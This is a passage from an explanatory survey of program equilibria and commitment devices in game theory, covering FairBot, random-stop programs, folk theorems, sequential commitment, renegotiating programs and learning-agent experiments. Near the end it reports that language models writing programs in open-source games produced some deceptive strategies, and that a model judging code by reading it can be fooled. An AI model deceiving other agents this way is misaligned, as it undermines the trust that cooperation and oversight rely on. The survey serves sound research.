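Cooperation is a best reply exactly when ε is at most 2/3. If ε is less than 2/3, any chance of defecting lowers player 1's payoff. At ε = 2/3, player 1 gets 3 whatever *d* is, and above 2/3 defecting raises the payoff. For example, a player who always defects gets 1.3 when ε = 0.1 and 3.4 when ε = 0.8.

A deviating program can't cooperate only when another program is simulating it, because it receives the same text in the simulation as in the actual game and so can't tell them apart. Oesterheld compares the simulating program to tit-for-tat, except that it responds to the opponent's simulated action instead of the opponent's previous move.

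Programs with different values of ε also cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that the random-stop program cooperates with FairBot too. If FairBot cooperates, so does the random-stop program, whether it stops immediately or copies. So if it is provable that the random-stop program cooperates, then FairBot cooperates, and therefore the random-stop program does too. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that the random-stop program cooperates, so both programs cooperate.

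The random-stop program sometimes cooperates with an unconditional defector, so the note adjusts PrudentBot to accept a proof that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector with probability at least θ, where θ is no more than 1 − ε. If PrudentBot required proof that this defection was certain, it would defect against the random-stop program. With ε = 0.1, PrudentBot's player would then get 1.3 and the other player 0.9.

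The table shows what each program does against four kinds of opponent.

| Program | an exact copy | the same rule in a different text | a program that always cooperates | a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **exact-copy program** | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| **FairBot** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| **PrudentBot** | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |
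| **random-stop program** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates with probability ε |

FairBot, the adjusted PrudentBot and the random-stop program all cooperate with one another, and each pair is an equilibrium. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of them.

### More than one opponent

In a three-player game, a program might have to run both opponents, and each of those might run two more. Let *h* be the probability that such a program halts. It halts if it stops immediately, or if both of the programs it runs halt, so

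*h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*².

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues prove that if ε is less than ½, the probability of halting is at most ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, the program halts at most one time in nine.

They solve this by having each program draw its depth before it runs anything. The program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and proceeds as follows:

1. It counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. This count is its time step. If ε = 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, the time step is 3.
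2. If the time step is 0, it chooses an action immediately.
3. Otherwise, it runs every player's program on shorter versions of the list. Removing the first number leaves a time step of 2, removing two leaves 1, and removing three leaves 0.
4. It treats the resulting actions as the history of a repeated game and applies a repeated-game strategy to them.

Every simulated program of this kind has a lower time step than the program that runs it, so the nesting must end. The expected number of runs is still infinite for small ε, but most of them are duplicates. If the program stores and reuses results, the expected running time becomes finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε, provided the strategy is quick to compute.

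The payoffs these programs can reach depend on whether all the players' programs receive the same list. For the case where they do, Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem for any number of players. For small enough ε, equilibria support every payoff that a correlated strategy can produce and that gives each player strictly more than their minmax value. In fight or relinquish, this includes (5, 5) and payoffs arbitrarily close to (2, 8). The theorem doesn't cover (2, 8) itself, because player 1 gets exactly the minmax value there, but commitment devices can support it.

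### When the programs draw separately

These programs can't support every payoff in Tennenholtz's theorem if each has its own list. Cooper and colleagues show this with a trust game. Player 1 has $3 and either keeps it or sends it to player 2, in which case the money doubles to $6. Player 2 is either greedy and keeps everything, or fair and returns $4.

| | greedy | fair |
|---|---|---|
| **keep** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
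| **send** | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

The minmax values are 3 for player 1 and 0 for player 2, so Tennenholtz's programs can support the payoffs (4, 2), which result when player 1 sends the money and player 2 is fair. Suppose the players use the time-step programs instead, and player 1's program sends the money unless a simulation shows player 2's program being greedy.

Player 2 can exploit this with a program that looks at the random number just after the one that fixed its time step, and is greedy if that number is below ¼. Every simulation inside player 1's program uses the same number for this, because removing numbers from the front of a list doesn't change the later ones. Player 1's program therefore sees greed in all of its simulations or in none, and it sees greed only a quarter of the time. Player 2's program makes its actual choice from a separate list. So player 1 sends the money at least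 three quarters of the time, whether or not player 2 is about to be greedy, and player 2 expects at least

¾ × (¾ × 2 + ¼ × 6) = 2.25.

This is more than the 2 that player 2 gets by being fair, so the agreement isn't an equilibrium.

In this game, player 1 can do better with a different simulation. Player 2 submits a program that is always fair and runs no other program. Player 1's program runs player 2's program twice with independent random numbers and sends the money only if both results are fair. If player 2 switches to a program that is greedy with probability *q*, player 2's expected payoff is (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*) = 2 − 6*q*² + 4*q*³, which is never more than 2, so the original pair of programs is an equilibrium.

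A second example shows that better simulation isn't always enough. Three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and if all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two or more defect, the two lowest-numbered defectors get 14 each. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third pirate does.

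If pirate 1's program defects with probability ¾, the other two programs each detect this with probability at most ¾. Because their lists are separate, one may detect it when the other doesn't. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 expects 10.75. If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 expects about 10.66. Either way, pirate 1 expects more than 10. With a shared list, the other two would both hire lawyers whenever they detected the deviation, which is why the folk theorem holds in that case.

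Cooper and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on halting, programs that learn about each other only by simulation can't make the pirates cooperate without shared randomness. A program can detect a deviation only if it happens at a lower time step than its own. Consider the highest step that pirate 1's program reaches or exceeds at least ¾ of the time, and suppose it defects from that step on. To deter this, pirate 2's program must be at a higher step at least ¾ of the time. By the same reasoning, deterring pirate 2 requires pirate 1's program to be at a still higher step at least ¾ of the time. But pirate 1's program reaches higher steps less than ¾ of the time, so the programs can't deter both pirates from defecting.

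Separate lists are enough when each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action, as in the prisoner's dilemma. It then makes no difference whether the punishments coincide. In the earlier three-player game, where player 1 can take 3 from a defector, a player gains 5 by defecting and loses 3 from each of the two punishments. Each punisher detects the defection with probability at least 1 − ε, so cooperation is an equilibrium for any ε below 1/6.

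### What carries over to devices

A set of programs that all halt against one another forms a device space, so any equilibrium among them is also an equilibrium among devices with the same responses. If the programs randomize, the responses are probabilities. With ε = 0.1, the random-stop program and the two unconditional programs give these expected payoffs.

| | random-stop | always cooperates | always defects |
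|---|---|---|---|
| **random-stop** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0.9, 1.3 |
| **always cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **always defects** | 1.3, 0.9 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A device space can contain this table, but the table doesn't explain how a device arrives at its response. The results on halting and proof therefore have no counterpart for devices. Someone who designs a device to imitate FairBot has to specify what two of them do when they meet, and the definition of a device space permits either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. For programs, Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate. Similarly, a device could follow the random-stop rule with ε = 0, cooperating with its own kind and always defecting against a defector. Two programs with ε = 0 would run each other forever, so programs need a positive ε, which gives them a small chance of cooperating with a defector.

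The payoff calculations carry over because they depend only on the responses. But private play is a problem for programs that react to behaviour. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects, so neither of those programs can serve as a neutral device. A voluntary device space would need separate neutral devices, and FairBot would have to treat them all alike.

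Suppose a device that normally cooperates with its own kind also cooperates with every uncommitted player with probability *c*. An uncommitted player who defects then gets 4*c* + (1 − *c*) = 1 + 3*c*, which is no more than 3 if *c* is at most 2/3, the same limit as for ε. So a device can cooperate with players who opt out up to two-thirds of the time without making it profitable to opt out.

Another test of a device space is whether its devices respond in the same way to opponents that behave alike. Cooper and colleagues count this uniform treatment as an advantage of simulation. The original divorce example passes the test, since every lawyer responds to a tough lawyer as they would to a spouse who defects in person. The devices in the proof of the commitment folk theorem fail it. In fight or relinquish, suppose player 1's device proposes that player 1 always fight and player 2 always relinquish,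 with fighting as the fallback. This device fights against every opponent, as the neutral fighting device does. But if player 2's device contains the same proposal and also falls back on fighting, it relinquishes against player 1's proposing device and fights against the neutral one.

Wording, at least, does not affect these devices, because a proposal is a set of probabilities, not a text. Two players who describe the same lottery in different words have made the same proposal. Wording becomes a problem again when someone writes the devices as contracts or programs, and proof and simulation can help with that.

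Ignoring too many differences between devices also prevents cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* studies programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. Suppose either player can always switch to a program that takes any action they like, without the opponent's program being able to detect the change. Then every pure equilibrium of the program game produces a pure Nash equilibrium of the base game.

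The proof uses only the programs' responses, so it applies to devices too. A player who can change their action without changing the other player's response faces the same choice as in the base game. The two shops were in this position when their rules could depend only on each other's posted prices. In the prisoner's dilemma, a device can therefore accept many partners, but it must be able to distinguish them from one that would defect.

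## Which of the many equilibria would be played?

The complete device space for fight or relinquish has an equilibrium for every payoff pair in the triangle with corners (2, 2), (2, 8) and (8, 2). The players can reach (5, 5), but they can also reach (3, 3), which is worse for both, or (2, 2), which they could have had without devices. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is an equilibrium alongside mutual cooperation. The commitment folk theorem shows that all these payoffs are possible but doesn't determine which one the players will reach. Kalai and colleagues note that although each player chooses a device alone, the players need a high degree of coordination because there are so many equilibria.

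### When proposals clash

Suppose player 1 proposes the lottery worth (5, 5), player 2 proposes the one worth (4, 6), and both choose fighting as the fallback. Because the proposals differ, the response rule makes both players fight, and each gets 2. Either lottery would have given both players at least twice that. Yet each device is part of an equilibrium and would have been a best reply to a matching proposal.

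If the players consider only these two lotteries, choosing a proposal is itself a small game.

| | player 2 proposes (5, 5) | player 2 proposes (4, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| **player 1 proposes (5, 5)** | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| **player 1 proposes (4, 6)** | 2, 2 | 4, 6 |

As in the custody dispute, both players want to agree, but each prefers a different agreement. Besides the two agreements, this game has an equilibrium in which both players choose their proposals at random. Player 1 proposes (5, 5) with probability 4/7, and player 2 does so with probability 2/5. Their proposals then match with probability 17/35, just under half, and their expected payoffs are 3.2 and about 3.71. Any other proposal would never match and yield at most 2, so these random choices are also an equilibrium of the full device game. The players' proposals can therefore fail to match even when both have correct expectations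 about each other.

The risk grows with the number of possible agreements. If all probabilities are multiples of 1/100, there are 61 lotteries on the sloping side of the triangle. Two players who each picked one of them at random would match with probability 1/61 and get about 2.05 each on average. The divorce example avoided this problem only because each spouse could hire just one kind of cooperative lawyer.

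### Talking before signing

Kalai and colleagues suggest that players could settle on an equilibrium through cheap talk, which is nonbinding communication that has no direct effect on payoffs. In their real estate example, a buyer and a seller who choose contracts without talking are unlikely to sign the same one. If they can talk first, Kalai and colleagues think it "fairly likely" that they will, as real buyers and sellers do.

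Talk is more useful with commitment devices than in the base game. In the base game, player 2 has no reason to believe player 1's promise to relinquish, because player 1 would do better by fighting. But with commitment devices, if both players say they will propose the lottery worth (5, 5), each does best by keeping their word as long as they expect the other to.

Even after talking, the players may still disagree about which lottery to propose. Player 2 can insist on (4, 6) and player 1 on (5, 5), and if each expects the other to give way, they will make incompatible proposals. According to DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, the economist Matthew Rabin proved that if players who bargain after such talk come to know each other's strategies, each gets at least the payoff from the efficient outcome that is worst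 for them. This minimum isn't guaranteed if they only have beliefs about each other that may be wrong.

The players might also settle on an agreement that stands out, which Schelling called a focal point. In fight or relinquish, (5, 5) is the obvious candidate. Chlass and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, offer some evidence that people don't demand as much as a commitment would let them. They studied the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a division of a sum and a responder accepts or rejects it. If only the responder can commit in advance to rejecting low offers, the responder has the same incentives as a proposer in the ordinary game. But the responders' commitments were less aggressive than the proposers' offers. Because the ultimatum game doesn't involve choosing a device, this result gives only indirect support for expecting an even split.

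### Offering fewer devices

Kalai and colleagues suggest that whoever builds the device space could leave out the unwanted agreements. For example, if every committed device in the fight or relinquish game proposes even odds, nobody can propose (4, 6). Kalai and colleagues credit the idea to work by John Nash and by Howard Raiffa in 1953 and by Kalai and Rosenthal in 1978.

To do this, the designer has to know the payoffs. In fight or relinquish, an even lottery over the two outcomes in which one player gives way is worth 5 to each player. In the prisoner's dilemma, an even lottery over (D, C) and (C, D) is worth only 2 to each, while mutual cooperation is worth 3. The complete device space works for both games because the players choose the lottery themselves.

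The designer also cannot remove a bad equilibrium of the base game while leaving the players free to opt out. Neutral devices that play an equilibrium of the base game are in equilibrium with each other, just as programs that always play those actions are. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium in every voluntary device space for the prisoner's dilemma, as long as the players choose their devices simultaneously.

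### Committing in turn

In *Sequential Commitment Games* (Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz, 2015), players commit one after another. In the base games, players take turns and see all earlier moves. A mediator knows who moves when, but not the payoffs. Before play begins, the mediator goes through the decision points in a fixed order. At each one, the mediator asks the player who would move there whether they want to commit to an action. The answers are public and irrevocable, and a player may decline.

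One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, in which player 2 sees player 1's action before choosing. Without commitments, both defect. But player 2 can commit to cooperating after player 1 cooperates. This commitment doesn't depend on any other commitment, and it gives player 1 a reason to cooperate, so both do. Mutual cooperation is the only subgame-perfect outcome, whatever order the mediator uses. If the players made their commitments simultaneously, mutual defection would also be an equilibrium.

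In other games, the order matters. In another of their examples, player 1 chooses a branch and player 2 then chooses between two outcomes.

| Player 1's choice | Player 2 can choose |
|---|---|
| **left** | (1, 4) or (3, 3) |
| **right** | (0, 0) or (2, 2) |

Suppose the mediator asks player 1 first. If player 1 declines to commit, player 2 can commit to choosing (1, 4) if player 1 goes left and (0, 0) if player 1 goes right, so player 1 will go left and get 1. To avoid this, player 1 commits to going right, and player 2 chooses (2, 2), although both would prefer (3, 3). If the mediator asks player 2 first, player 2 makes the same two commitments and the outcome is (1, 4). This is efficient because no other outcome is better for both players, but player 1 does worse than under the first order, which led to the inefficient (2, 2).

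Arieli and colleagues prove that a two-player game has only one subgame-perfect outcome, and that this outcome is efficient, if the mediator asks about each decision point immediately after asking about all the points that could follow it. This holds for any payoffs in which no player is indifferent between two outcomes that differ for the other. Such an order always exists, but there may be several, and they may lead to different efficient outcomes. In one example, whichever player commits first gives up an outcome of their own, which forces the other to accept the agreement that gives the first player 2 and the other player 1. The mediator's choice of order can therefore favour one player, even unintentionally.

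With four players, there may be no safe order. Arieli and colleagues construct a game tree with 31 decision points and show that, for every possible order, some payoffs lead to an outcome that is worse for everyone than another available one. A smaller example shows how this can happen:

- Player 3 commits first, either to an outcome worth 3 to everyone or to one worth 1 to everyone.
- If player 3 commits to the 3, player 4 commits to an alternative that gives player 3 a payoff of −3 and everyone else 4.
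- Player 3 could deter this by threatening to steer the game to (2, 5, −2, −2), which would hurt player 4 too. But player 1 can block that outcome, and will do so if the 3 is available instead.
- If player 3 commits to the 1, player 1 prefers the 2 and no longer blocks it. The threat works, player 4 backs down, and everyone gets 1.

The journal version, *Sequential commitment games* (2017), reports the positive result for two players and the failure with four. The working paper leaves the case of three players open.

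### Several rounds of offers

In *Commitment Design*, a draft marked "preliminary and incomplete", Xiong (2018) claims that a different procedure always leads to efficiency, with any number of players. Xiong contrasts this result with the four-player impossibility and with the commitment folk theorem, which also allows inefficient equilibria.

The procedure has up to *K* rounds of negotiation. In each round, the players take turns announcing a complete strategy for the base game, then take turns accepting or rejecting the whole list. If everyone accepts, the strategies become binding. If anyone rejects the list, the next round begins. If the last round fails, the players play the base game without commitments.

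In the prisoner's dilemma where player 2 moves second, one round is enough. Player 1 announces cooperation, player 2 announces matching, and both accept because each gets 3 from the deal and would get 1 without it. A player who would get 0 from a deal rejects it.

The general proof compares *K* rounds with *K* − 1. Any player can reject the first list and get what they would have got with one round fewer, so an extra round never lowers anyone's equilibrium payoff. If the outcome with *K* − 1 rounds is inefficient, the players can propose something better, and Xiong uses backward induction to show that the extra round makes everyone strictly better off. The base game has finitely many outcomes, so these improvements must stop, and having one more round than there are outcomes is enough to reach an efficient one.

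This procedure avoids the trap in the four-player example because no commitment takes effect until everyone has accepted. So player 3 can offer the outcome worth 3 to each player and still threaten player 4 if the offer fails.

Xiong's main theorem assumes that the base game is finite and that the players know one another's payoffs, see all earlier moves, and reason correctly through every later round. It also assumes that an authority can punish anyone who breaks a commitment with a penalty that is worse for every player than any outcome of the game. As in the theorem of Arieli and colleagues, a player can be indifferent between two outcomes only if every other player is too. Without this last condition, Xiong proves only that at least one equilibrium is efficient.

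Fight or relinquish violates two of these assumptions. The players move simultaneously, and player 1 gets 0 from both (0, 10) and (0, 0). Xiong extends the theorem to simultaneous moves in two ways. One version penalizes everyone if negotiations fail, so the players can no longer choose to play without an agreement. The other makes the announced strategies binding unless everyone rejects them in the last round, and it guarantees only that some equilibrium is efficient.

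Moreover, Xiong's definition of efficiency compares single outcomes, not lotteries. In fight or relinquish, no single outcome is better for both players than mutual fighting, so (2, 2) counts as efficient. The theorem would hold even if the players never reached (5, 5).

Players can sometimes coordinate through repeated commitments even if they commit simultaneously. In *Coordinating by Not Committing*, Dutta and Ishii (2013) let players rule out some of their own actions over several periods before they act. Dutta and Ishii find a unique, efficient outcome in pure coordination games and in the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting together but each is safer hunting alone. In those games, unlike in fight or relinquish, the players agree on which outcome is best.

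### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues look for a way to limit the damage when players fail to coordinate. They study program games without assuming that the players reach a Nash equilibrium. Each player submits the program they expect to do best, given their beliefs about the other's program, and those beliefs may be wrong.

In their main example, two people each have a program that negotiates the time of a meeting. The first slot gives payoffs of (3, 1), the second (1, 3) and the third (1, 1). If the programs choose different slots, the people don't meet and both get 0. Each person may believe that the other's program will probably give way if their own always insists on their favourite slot. If both then submit insistent programs, they never meet. The programs can read each other's code, but this doesn't help because neither uses what it reads.

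A renegotiating program adds a second stage to an ordinary program, which serves as its default:

1. It works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
2. It applies a rule that replaces a bad outcome with one that is at least as good for both players.
3. If the other program's rule selects the same replacement, it plays its part in that outcome. Otherwise, it plays its default.

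In the meeting example, both rules could replace any disagreement with the third slot. If the rules clash, the players get the payoffs they would have had without renegotiation. The change can therefore help both players and can't hurt either, whatever their defaults are. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the term "safe Pareto improvement" for such changes.

But choosing a replacement can raise the original problem again. For example, player 1's rule might select (5, 5) while player 2's selects (4, 6). DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable replacements, which may depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an efficient point from the overlap. If the sets don't overlap, both programs play their defaults.

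Suppose the default in fight or relinquish is mutual fighting, and each player accepts their preferred lottery or anything that is no better for either player, down to (2, 2). Player 1 accepts payoffs up to (5, 5), and player 2 accepts payoffs up to (4, 6). The best point that both accept is (4, 5). They can reach it with a lottery in which player 1 wins 40% of the time, player 2 wins 50% of the time, and both relinquish otherwise. Their total payoff is one unit less than under an efficient agreement, but player 1 gets 2 more than from fighting and player 2 gets 3 more.

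However, these sets don't discourage players from demanding more. If player 1 holds out for (8, 2) instead of (5, 5), the best point in the overlap is (4, 2). Player 1 still gets 4, but player 2 gets no more than it would from fighting. If both players hold out for 8, the overlap contains only (2, 2).

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the players will choose programs that give each of them at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome. In the custody dispute, this guarantees each parent at least 2, instead of the 0 they get when both insist. In fight or relinquish, the guarantee doesn't help the players. One efficient outcome gives player 1 the 10 and player 2 nothing, and another does the reverse, so the guaranteed payoff is 0, which is less than the 2 from fighting. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no higher guarantee is possible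 in general, even if the programs renegotiate repeatedly.

The most important assumption is that each player is certain the other's program won't respond less favourably because theirs is willing to renegotiate or accepts certain additional outcomes. When two programs have the same expected payoff, a player must also prefer the one that accepts more outcomes. The programs must read each other's code precisely and recognize the renegotiation procedure in it, which brings back some of the fragility of exact matching. The players also need the same selection rule, although DiGiovanni and colleagues show that they have no conflict of interest over which one.

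A device space could build the same procedure into its response rule by having devices submit sets of lotteries instead of a single proposal. The agreement on (5, 5) would remain an equilibrium. If player 2 accepts nothing that gives player 1 more than 5, player 1 can't gain by asking for more. The original response rule punishes every mismatch, which is harsher than necessary to support this agreement.

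### Do learning agents find these equilibria?

None of these theorems explains how players would find a good device or program. In several experiments, software agents learned to make commitments or language models wrote programs, but none gave agents the device space from the folk theorem.

Zhu and colleagues' setup is the closest to cheap talk followed by a contract. Agents propose actions, not devices or code, and the combined plan binds only if every agent commits to it. The agents learn by trial and error what to propose, when to commit, and what to do if there is no agreement.

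In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection −2, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it. Their total payoff, averaged over ten training runs, converged to −2. Agents that learned independently, without any way to commit, ended up defecting, as did agents that could offer each other payments by contract. The agents with voluntary commitments defected whenever they had no agreement, so their cooperation was conditional.

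Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of this procedure, and Zhu and colleagues warn that agents may not explore enough to find the better one. Their training method therefore includes an optional penalty for proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting without an agreement. With this penalty, groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents learned to contribute to a shared pool, even though each would rather let the others contribute. They accepted the joint plan more than 99% of the time. Because the penalty helps select the equilibrium, these results don't show that self-interest alone would lead agents there.

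Another game that Zhu and colleagues tested resembles fight or relinquish. If only one agent gives way, it gets −1 and the other gets 2. Otherwise both get 0, so no single pair of actions benefits both. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, which gives each of them one unit every two rounds. Turn-taking replaces the lottery here, as it does in the classic folk theorem. So the experiment shows that agents can learn to share gains over time, but it doesn't test whether they could agree on the odds of a single lottery draw.

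Learned agreements aren't necessarily fair. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) cite earlier experiments in which one agent learned to propose a contract that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation. They also warn that a mediator who vouches for how the agents were trained can effectively dictate which equilibrium they reach.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, the agents submit programs and take turns revising them. At each turn, OpenAI's language model o4-mini reads one agent's program and writes a program for the other agent in response. The finished programs don't read each other, so they don't make the kind of conditional commitment that Tennenholtz's programs do.

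The games in this study also involve no conflict over the best outcome. In three of them, both agents receive the same payoff. One of these, the climbing game, pays each agent 11 for the best pair of actions but −30 if one of them chooses the second action instead. The programs quickly reached the best total payoff of 22 in that game and the best total of 6 in a simpler one. In a fourth task, where two agents had to collect food together on a grid, some runs came close to the best known score of about 0.554, but the average was unstable. The procedure ends by selecting whichever pair of programs had the highest total payoff during training, so it favours efficient outcomes by design. It does not show what happens when the players want different efficient outcomes.

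In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) study a setting closer to Tennenholtz's, where language models submit programs that can base their moves on each other's code. They test how well the models predict and classify what programs will do, and examine the approximate equilibria the models reach in pairs and in evolving populations. Some of the resulting strategies are cooperative, some maximize the player's own payoff, and some are deceptive.

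This variety is compatible with the folk theorems, which allow many outcomes, but it doesn't single out an equilibrium. The models also adapt their programs over repeated games, so some of their cooperation may come from repetition, whereas the theorems obtain cooperation in a single game. Deception is a further difficulty when players try to cooperate with unfamiliar programs, because a model that judges code by reading it can be wrong about what the code will do, a risk that a program avoids if it only checks for an exact copy.
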